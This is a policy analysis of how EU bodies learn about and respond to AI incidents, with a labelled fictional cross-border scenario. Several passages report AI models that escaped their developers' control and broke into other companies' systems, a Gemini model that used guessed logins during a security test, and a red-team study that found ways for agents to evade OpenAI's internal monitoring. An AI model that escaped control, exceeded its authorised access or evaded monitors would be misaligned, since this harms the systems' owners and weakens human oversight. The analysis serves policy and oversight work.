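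The AI Office sent its first known questions about ten weeks after gaining its powers, which is reasonably quick for a supervisory inquiry. It is a worrying model for an emergency, though, mainly because four months after the breach the Commission was still asking where the EU had been affected. It may have had a rough idea and wanted the companies to confirm it in writing. But if it did not know, it could not have told EU-CyCLONe which governments to call. This episode strengthens the case for adding a field for affected member states to the reporting template.

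Much of the outside evidence about OpenAI's controls came from METR, a private organisation that evaluates AI models. On 22 October it published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, had spent three weeks with deep access to the system that OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid that monitoring. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring any of its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error, often by carrying out tasks. OpenAI has since announced, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, that it monitors every such run for its most capable models.

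METR's findings matter to the AI Office because a company can't report an escape that it hasn't noticed. The Commission has had the power to demand access comparable to METR's since August, but no public sign shows that it has used this power on either company. It could learn a good deal from METR's report, and probably has, but METR had its access only because OpenAI allowed it.

The crisis bodies had no obvious role in these events. Nobody has reported that a European hospital or power company lost service because of the escaped models. The cyber authorities still had a reason to know about them, because a model that can break into one company's systems without being asked to could break into others. CSIRTs would want a description of how such a model behaves. It is not public whether the AI Office gave them one in July.

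Google announced in September that one of its Gemini models had also entered three companies' systems during a security test. According to Soares, the model had guessed login details that it treated as within the scope of the test. Three leading developers had by then disclosed similar events within about two months, so the AI Office will probably have to deal with another.

### The PHP flaws

The October episode began when security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to examine PHP, which runs an estimated 70% of websites, and found two critical flaws. They reported the flaws to PHP's developers, who released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

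Word of the flaws, soon known as PHP2Shell, had leaked early. Many people feared that attackers would use AI to work out how to exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK knew of no mass exploitation.

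It is hard to say what part the EU played, because there seems to be no public account of how the CSIRTs Network or EU-CyCLONe coordinated the response, or of whether either network changed its mode of work. National CSIRTs probably published advisories, as they routinely do for flaws this serious.

The law required little reporting. No AI system had malfunctioned, so the AI Act did not apply. The Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting rules had taken effect six weeks earlier, requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Its requirements are lighter for volunteer-run software than for commercial products. It is debatable whether they cover an attack on a decoy, because the decoy's owner wants it to be attacked. Under NIS2, it was unclear whether a European company that closed its website as a precaution had suffered a significant incident.

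A flaw in software this common could nevertheless hurt every member state on the same day, and a few researchers and open-source developers knew about it first. Some of these developers were already overwhelmed. According to ENISA, the team behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed its programme for reporting flaws in January 2026 because it could not cope with the number of AI-generated reports. The quality of such reports has since improved, so maintainers now have more real flaws to fix.

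The Action Plan had already promised a pilot campaign to address this problem. The campaign, due in the last quarter of 2026, would match important open-source projects with sponsors who would lend them staff or AI tools. The PHP flaws came to light in October. A well-run campaign might help with the next set of flaws, but it would do little for the website owners, who still have to install each fix themselves.

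The outcome was good, but it isn't clear why. Developers produced the fixes quickly, large sites protected themselves, and attackers may have been slower than people feared. The outcome therefore doesn't show whether the European networks would have coped with mass exploitation.

### The attack on the Commission

On 22 October, the day after PHP's developers released their fixes, the Commission detected an attack on its own systems. No public evidence connects the two events. On 26 October, an initial investigation confirmed the attack, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026).

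The disruption to internal applications lasted about ten days and mainly affected staff services. For several days officials could not open Sysper, the system that handles their pay, leave and timesheets, while Outlook reportedly kept working (The Brussels Times, *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems*, 2026). An EU official told Politico that CERT-EU had identified the attackers' tool as ARTEX, a publicly available AI program for finding weaknesses in computer systems. The Commission would not name the tool.

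The Commission's Corporate Management Board, its highest internal body for crises, held an urgent meeting in early November, more than a week after the attack had been confirmed internally. Virkkunen briefed the other commissioners on 18 November. Politico broke the story the next morning, and the Commission then confirmed it.

The public therefore waited four weeks, much longer than after two other attacks on the Commission that year. The Paypers' *European Commission responds to cyberattack on mobile infrastructure* and Bloomberg Government's *European Commission’s Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026) give the dates for those.

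| Target | Date of the breach or its detection | Public by | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| System that manages staff phones | 30 January | 6 February | 7 days |
| Account with Amazon's cloud service | 24 March | 27 March | 3 days |
| Internal applications and EU Academy | 22 October | 19 November | 28 days |

Regnier defended the silence by saying that revealing countermeasures could make them less effective. That is a good reason to keep the countermeasures secret, but a much weaker reason not to mention the attack at all. However, announcing an attack while the intruder may still be inside can be a mistake. The Commission had cleaned the phone system within nine hours, whereas in November it still would not confirm that the AI-assisted campaign was over. The Commission's own staff were not persuaded, judging by Euronews' *Commission staff angered by lack of communication on cyberattack* (2026).

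On 19 November, Regnier said there was no evidence of a data breach affecting Commission staff as a whole. Four days later, he confirmed that the campaign had leaked personal data of users of EU Academy, the Commission's online learning site, as The News International's *EU Commission shuts down EU Academy after cyberattack data leak* (2026) reports. The two statements are consistent, because the first was only about staff and didn't show that other personal data was safe.

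The leaked data included names and email addresses, according to *Κυβερνοεπίθεση στην Κομισιόν* (Παναγιωτοπούλου, 2026). The Commission took the site offline for security reasons and posted a notice about the leak there instead of emailing each user. It had informed the European Data Protection Supervisor. The number of people affected was not known, and an unnamed official said the affair was not over.

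By law and established practice, the EU's institutions were responsible for handling this incident, with CERT-EU in the lead. EU-CyCLONe would have had a role if the same attackers had also targeted national governments, but the Commission has not said whether they did. It is also not public whether the cyber officials asked the AI Office for help. If ARTEX runs on a general-purpose model, the Office might have been able to find out which one and ask its provider to cut off the attackers' access.

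The attack also showed that the EU's crisis response depends on an institution that can itself be attacked, a weakness the crisis plans hardly discuss. The Commission writes the shared reports for the IPCR, runs the ERCC and connects almost every channel described in the previous section. In October it lost its timesheets, but if the attackers had reached CECIS, the system through which countries request emergency aid, the damage would have spread well beyond Brussels. National authorities would be wise to keep a list of telephone numbers on paper in case these systems fail.

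### The Commission and its critics

The Commission believes Europe has the rules it needs and is now using them. It can point to the information requests, the likely investigations and the Action Plan. On 16 November, the AI Office also presented an overview of incidents to the Act's Advisory Forum, a group of outside organisations. Virkkunen told the Financial Times that incidents like the Hugging Face breach are often international and likely to happen again, so Brussels is also raising them in the G7, the G20 and the UN, as Uuk reports.

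Critics think the EU is moving too slowly given the risk. In November, The Future Society, the French AI safety centre CeSIA and Pour Demain sent an open letter to the European Council, where the EU's heads of government meet. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they describe a "seismic shift" in risk during 2026, driven by models such as Mythos. They want the Commission to use its full powers and companies' declarations to be checked. They also want the EU to support a Technology Stability Board for AI, an international body that Canada has proposed.

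The letter's signatories state that AI systems outside their developers' control have attacked European computer systems. The Commission was still asking the companies about this, and the claim cannot currently be checked. If it is true, the authorities went months without publicly accounting for a breach of European systems. The Commission could correct any overstatement by publishing what it knows.

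Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, went further and told Soares that current safeguards are "entirely inadequate". The four episodes support a narrower criticism, that Europe's authorities usually learned the facts late and shared them even later. Companies or independent researchers knew first in three cases. In the fourth, the Commission knew first and the public heard from a journalist. The episodes don't quite support Hobbs's broader claim, because nobody died, the PHP fixes arrived in time for most people, and the Commission restored most of its systems.

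Full enforcement of the AI Act, the letter's main demand, would press OpenAI and Anthropic to contain their models and report quickly. But it would have made little difference to the PHP flaws, where the AI worked as intended, and perhaps none to the attack on the Commission, unless the model behind the tool had a provider that neglected its duties. Those two cases needed cyber authorities to communicate quickly, which none of the letter's three requests addresses.

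The episodes also left most of the crisis arrangements untested. No government asked for generators or doctors, no ministers met under the IPCR, and no company defied an order to withdraw a model. The high-risk rules did not yet apply. Four cases are a small sample, and a biased one, because incidents that officials handled quickly and discreetly would not have made the news.

The incidents that came closest to physical damage that autumn may have had nothing to do with AI. In early November, refrigerators and freezers warmed up in dozens of Belgian supermarkets, and shops had to throw food away. Hundreds of French supermarkets had reported similar attacks in October. As of 19 November, according to The Brussels Times, nobody had confirmed a link between the Belgian and French incidents or conclusively established the cause in Belgium.

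## A worked example of one AI failure in four member states

This fictional case applies the actual EU rules. An update to a general-purpose AI model disrupts the electricity supply in two countries and hospitals in a third. A fourth country uses the same software, but no one there notices a problem. If every company took all the time it is allowed, the AI Office would get its first report from the model's developer after two days, and the fourth country might wait 17 days for an official alert.

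### The case

At 06:00 on Monday 9 October 2028, an American developer updates its model. Power companies in Austria and Hungary use electricity control software from a German company that runs on this model. The software starts sending wrong switching commands, which cut power to several districts and destroy transformers that nobody keeps in stock.

A Dutch company has built hospital triage software on the same model. In Belgium the software keeps crashing, and three patients die that morning while they wait for treatment. Danish power companies and hospitals use both products, which have so far worked normally there.

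The timeline rests on these assumptions:

- The high-risk rules apply, and both products fall under them. This is less certain for the electricity software. In mid-2026 the Commission was still consulting on how to classify AI in critical infrastructure, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026).
- Both products went on sale after December 2027, so the exemption for older systems does not apply.
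- The rest of EU law is as it stood in December 2026, the guidance on Article 73 matches the 2025 draft, and all four countries have put NIS2 into national law.
- The model poses systemic risk, and its developer has signed the Code of Practice.
- Every company learns of the failure on Monday morning, suspects its own product at once, and then reports as late as the rules allow.

The last assumption is optimistic about how quickly companies would find the cause. The Future Society points out that confidentiality clauses usually stop the companies in an AI supply chain from seeing each other's data, so each can plausibly claim that the fault lies elsewhere. If the developer did not suspect its model until Wednesday, its deadlines would fall two days later.

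| Time since the failure | Reports due | Who receives them | Who may still not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours (Monday noon) | None | Nobody | The AI Office and Denmark; the other three governments know only about their own problems |
| 24 hours (Tuesday) | Early warnings under NIS2; the hospitals' notice of the deaths, if they blame the software | National CSIRTs; the Dutch company and the Belgian market surveillance authority | Denmark, and probably the AI Office |
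| 48 hours (Wednesday) | The developer's first report; the German company's report, if Article 73 covers it | AI Office; Austrian and Hungarian market surveillance authorities | Denmark; the CSIRTs may not know that AI is involved |
| 72 hours (Thursday) | Incident notifications under NIS2 | National CSIRTs | Denmark |
| 10 days (19 October) | The Dutch company's report on the deaths; the developer's, if it has not yet mentioned them | Belgian market surveillance authority; AI Office | Denmark, if no authority has sent an alert |
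| 15 days (24 October) | Reports on serious injuries and damaged property | Market surveillance authorities where the harm occurred; AI Office | Possibly still Denmark |

### Monday

By noon no company has had to report anything. The Austrian and Hungarian governments know about the blackouts but could easily misread them. The two countries' grids are connected, so energy officials would sensibly look first for an ordinary disturbance that had crossed the border. They would have no reason to connect the blackouts with three deaths in Belgium.

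The developer is best placed to see the connection, because an electricity customer and a hospital customer are both complaining a few hours after an update. It could call the AI Office at noon, but it is not required to.

The authorities already have the legal powers they would need, but they lack the evidence to use them. National cyber authorities could order power companies and hospitals to disconnect a product, market surveillance authorities could issue urgent bans without a hearing, and the Commission could restrict the model. Hospitals can go back to sorting patients by hand without anyone's permission, and that would probably save more lives on Monday than any order.

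Austria and Hungary can ask the ERCC for generators without knowing the cause. If they accepted an offer at noon, the generators would be due by midnight, though all the deliveries that the European Court of Auditors examined missed this 12-hour limit. The ERCC might therefore be the first EU office to hear from two of the affected countries, but their requests for generators wouldn't tell it about the software.

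### Tuesday

The power companies and hospitals must send their early warnings by 06:00, but they don't have to name any software in them.

The three national CSIRTs could compare their warnings through the CSIRTs Network. An analyst who asked which products had failed would get two names from two companies, and would have to ask what each product was built on to find the common cause. The Future Society reports that investigators often cannot determine which AI system was involved in an incident, how someone modified it from its base model, or where else people use it.

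In its draft guidance, the European Commission interprets the Act as requiring hospitals that have identified a serious incident to inform the market surveillance authority within 24 hours, as well as the provider. The Belgian authority could therefore learn of the deaths from the hospitals on Tuesday, nine days before the Dutch company has to report them. It would then have to notify the Commission immediately.

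This route works only if the hospitals have linked the deaths to the software. Staff in a crowded emergency department might not make that link for days, because patients sometimes die there even when the software works properly.

If the Belgian authority did hear on Tuesday, it could ban the triage software in Belgium the same day and would have to alert the other member states. Denmark would then know about the triage software but not the electricity software. Austria and Hungary could ban the electricity software in the same way if they suspected it.

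The first generators should have arrived by now. Austria could also have asked on Monday for specialists from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve to help restore the control systems. If it asked at noon, the specialists would arrive by Tuesday noon under the Cyber Blueprint's target, but ENISA legally has until Wednesday noon just to answer the request.

### Wednesday and Thursday

The developer's first report is due on Wednesday, because the destroyed transformers make this a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. EU time limits expressed in days normally do not count the day of the event, so the developer could argue that it has until midnight that night, 66 hours after the update.

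How the developer groups incidents in its reports can affect when the AI Office learns of the deaths. According to act legal, the Code lets a company cover similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest of them. The developer could report the blackouts and the deaths together on Wednesday, which would show the AI Office three affected countries at once. But it could also argue that a blackout and a failed triage system are not similar, report only the blackouts on Wednesday, and wait until day 10 to report the deaths.

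The German company may have to report on Wednesday as well. The draft guidance contradicts itself about the electricity sector, so a cautious company would report.

Once it has the developer's report, the Commission can demand more information within hours and consider an interim ban. To impose one, it would need initial evidence that the developer had broken the Act. Releasing an update with hardly any testing might well count as such evidence. If careful testing would have missed the fault, the Commission might not have that evidence, and would then have to rely on its ordinary power to restrict or withdraw a model.

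Other hospitals may depend on the model, so the Commission would do better to prohibit only the updated version. That would in effect make the developer restore the previous version, which a sensible developer would already have done on Monday.

However, a quick repair can destroy evidence. The German and Dutch companies must inform the authorities before making changes that could affect a later investigation. The American developer is not the provider of either product, so it could restore the old version, which would change both products, without telling any national authority. It should still restore the old version quickly, but keep a copy of the faulty version and its logs.

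On Thursday the power companies and hospitals must give their CSIRTs a first assessment of severity and impact, but they still don't have to give the cause. EU-CyCLONe could have activated as early as Monday, because the failure has significantly affected at least two member states. The Presidency could also have activated the IPCR by now.

By Thursday, generators and Reserve specialists could be working in Austria and Hungary, and medical teams could be in Belgium if it had asked for them. Neither the specialists nor the medical teams would be equipped to explain what went wrong inside the model.

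Belgium's health officials and Austria's energy officials may work with different EU colleagues, but the Council of the European Union asks the Commission to keep cyber measures consistent with requests for civil protection aid. This gives the Commission a reason to compare the generator requests with the CSIRTs' reports, and that would be a good time to invite the AI Office.

### Days 10 and 15

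The Dutch company must report the deaths to the Belgian authority by 19 October. The exception for sectors with their own reporting rules does not apply, because the draft's list of those sectors omits hospitals. The authority must tell the Commission immediately and take appropriate measures by 26 October. The draft would give the company 24 hours to respond to the authority's questions.

According to the European Commission, one aim of this reporting duty is to create "an early warning system" that helps authorities spot harmful patterns, but a report that arrives ten days after three deaths is rather late to serve as an early warning.

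Reports on serious injuries to surviving patients and on serious damage to property are due by 24 October. Authorities can still issue urgent bans if the danger remains. If the Austrian authority had decided on Wednesday 11 October that the case was not urgent and given the German company the minimum hearing period, that period would end only on 25 October.

The affected districts now need new transformers more than generators. The civil protection mechanism has delivered transformers to Ukraine, so it would be worth requesting some, but other countries can refuse to give up theirs.

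The power companies and hospitals must state the likely cause in their final NIS2 reports, which are due around 12 November.

### When someone could see a single cause

The developer could suspect on Monday that its update had caused all the failures. The AI Office could suspect the same about the failures in Austria, Hungary and Belgium on Wednesday, if the developer put everything in one report.

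It is harder to identify Denmark as affected because the report does not have to list who else uses the model. The developer may not know, because its customers are the German and Dutch software companies, and only they can be expected to know which Danish hospitals and power companies bought their products.

The AI Office can demand information from the developer, but national authorities supervise the two software companies. If the Austrian authority formally asked its German counterpart for the customer list, the answer could take 30 days.

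A much simpler way would be for the Commission to ask all 27 governments on Wednesday, through EU-CyCLONe, whether anyone in their country uses the two products. Danish officials could probably answer that afternoon. They could then tell hospitals to sort patients by hand and power companies to take manual control until the developer fixes the model.

If nobody asked, the first official warning to Denmark might be the Belgian authority's alert about the triage software. That alert could come as late as 26 October and would leave out the electricity software. Danish officials would more likely read about the failures in the news. The experts brought together by The Future Society observed that AI incidents become known mainly through journalism, social media and court cases.

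### Five variations

Each row of the table changes one fact and leaves the rest of the case alone.

| Changed fact | What opens | What closes or slows down | Latest date for the developer's first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 11 October |
| The services keep running but give dangerously wrong outputs | Nothing new | NIS2 probably closes; the two-day deadlines no longer apply | 19 October |
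| The power returns within a day | Nothing new | The two-day deadlines no longer apply | 19 October |
| The developer has not signed the Code | Nothing new | The report to the AI Office may slow down | No fixed date |
| An attacker caused the fault | Police and diplomatic channels; reports under the Cyber Resilience Act | Secrecy may slow down information sharing | 11 October |
| The triage software is a medical device | Reporting under medical device law | Article 73 closes for the deaths | 11 October |

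**Wrong outputs.** Suppose the triage software stays online but ranks strokes as minor complaints, and three people die. The electricity software misreports the load on power lines, but engineers notice in time and nobody loses power.

This is the worst of the five variations for the authorities. As with the emergency-call software described earlier, NIS2 probably doesn't apply, so the CSIRTs may not be told. The near miss on the grid is not a serious incident under the AI Act. Only the deaths clearly require a report, and the developer and the Dutch company both have ten days to send it.

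The power companies may still have another way to report the incident. According to the European Commission's summary, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires critical entities to report incidents that could significantly disrupt an essential service within 24 hours, whether or not anyone's data was compromised. But the report would go to the authority for critical entities, which might not think to call an AI supervisor.

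**A short power cut.** Suppose no transformers burn out and the lights are back on by Monday evening. The early warnings under NIS2 are still due on Tuesday, so the cyber authorities know as much as in the original scenario.

The AI authorities know much less than in the original case, although the model is just as dangerous. The disruption was reversible, so neither Article 73 nor the Code sets a two-day deadline for reporting it, and the developer can wait until day 10 to report the Belgian deaths. The generators would arrive too late to help much, and Austria and Hungary would probably cancel their requests.

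The separate two-day rule for widespread infringements probably would not apply to the German company, even though it has harmed people in two countries other than its own. Under the draft guidance, that rule covers only serious incidents, and a short power cut that injures nobody would rarely be one.

If the developer had not signed the Code, it would still have to report, and the Commission would have the same powers over it. Reports from the hospitals, the power companies and the two software companies would not change.

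The AI Office would no longer have a fixed date for hearing from the developer. It might first learn of the deaths from the Belgian authority, in a notice about Dutch triage software that did not mention the American model. It should ask the authority that supervises the Dutch company which model the software uses, then write to the developer, giving it a few hours to reply.

Suppose instead that criminals had tampered with the update before the developer released it. More channels would open, some of them faster. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the two software companies would probably have to warn a CSIRT and ENISA within 24 hours of learning that an incident had affected the security of their products, so the cyber authorities could have the names of both products on Tuesday. In the original case, the companies could argue that this duty did not apply because their software had merely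 malfunctioned.

Europol could help the national police, and the Council could consider sanctions if a foreign state was responsible. Article 73 would probably still apply, because the Belgian hospitals used the software as intended.

Once information had arrived, officials might be slower to pass it on, because investigators and intelligence services would want to keep some of it secret. Denmark would need only the names of the two products and advice to disconnect them, which officials could share without revealing anything about the suspects.

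If the triage software legally counts as a medical device, the Dutch company reports the deaths to the health authorities responsible for devices. It has up to ten days, the same as under the AI Act.

The electricity failure and the developer's report are unaffected, so the AI Office would still hear by 11 October. But Belgium's AI authority might not receive the company's account of the deaths at all. Officials trying to connect the events in the four countries would have to talk to device regulators as well as cyber, energy and AI authorities.

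### What the law fixes and what officials decide

The dates in the original case look precise, but most of the important steps depend on somebody's judgement.

| Step | What the rules fix | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| First warnings from power companies and hospitals | 24 hours, to a CSIRT | Whether to mention the AI product |
| The developer's report | Two days, under the voluntary Code | When it "became aware", and whether to include the Belgian deaths |
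| Warning Denmark | An alert to all member states if an authority acts against a serious risk | Whether to ask other countries who uses the products before then |
| Stopping the model | Only the Commission can order it | Whether the evidence is good enough, and whether to stop the model or just the update |
| Stopping the two products | National authorities can order it, each in its own country | Whether the risk is urgent enough to skip the hearing |
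| Sending aid | 12 hours for energy equipment once the country accepts it; 48 hours for ENISA's answer | Whether to ask for help, and for what |
| Involving ministers | The Presidency can activate the IPCR at any time | Whether this is a crisis yet |

The Presidency could take until Thursday to activate the IPCR without necessarily making anything worse, because the power companies, hospitals and aid teams would keep working. A delay in asking who else uses the software is much more dangerous, and asking takes almost no effort.

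### Published exercises

Nobody seems to have published an exercise that closely resembles this case. The closest match is RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, which covers three sessions. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an imaginary crisis instead of deploying people or equipment.

The participants spent much of their time on questions of judgement, including how fast and how large AI-enabled cyberattacks had to become before they were a national crisis. They had no reliable way to test the model's risks themselves, so the government had to depend on what the developer chose to tell it.

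The AI Office would face a similar problem on Wednesday, when nearly all its information would come from the company that caused the failure. It would be somewhat better off than the government in the exercise, because it can demand access to the model and evaluate it. But even a quick evaluation would probably take longer than Denmark could safely wait.

In RAND's game, the government had also publicly supported and funded the developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. European governments in the invented case can act more easily because the developer is American. If it were European, its home government might press the Commission for a narrower order or more time.

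Other exercises have covered cross-border coordination without focusing on AI. In June 2025, national officials, companies, NATO representatives, lawyers and civil society groups worked through a simulated cyber crisis in Brussels, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Tabletop Exercise on European Cyber Resilience*. They discussed how to coordinate a response and share information between countries, but the exercise lasted only half a day.

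The EU's crisis exercise, EU Integrated Resolve, ran from 19 October to 20 November 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU crisis exercise simulates 'hybrid threats' across borders* (2026) describes scenarios inside and outside the EU that combined several kinds of threat. Three days after the exercise began, the Commission detected the real AI-assisted attack on its own systems. The public description of the exercise does not mention AI. A hybrid threat also normally involves a hostile actor, but the invented case could happen without one.

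Organisers could turn the case into an exercise fairly cheaply. They would need teams for the four countries, the AI Office, EU-CyCLONe, the ERCC and the three companies, and they could give each team only the information it would have at each hour of a real incident. Denmark would have no problems at the start, and the most useful result would be the number of hours before somebody contacted the Danish team.
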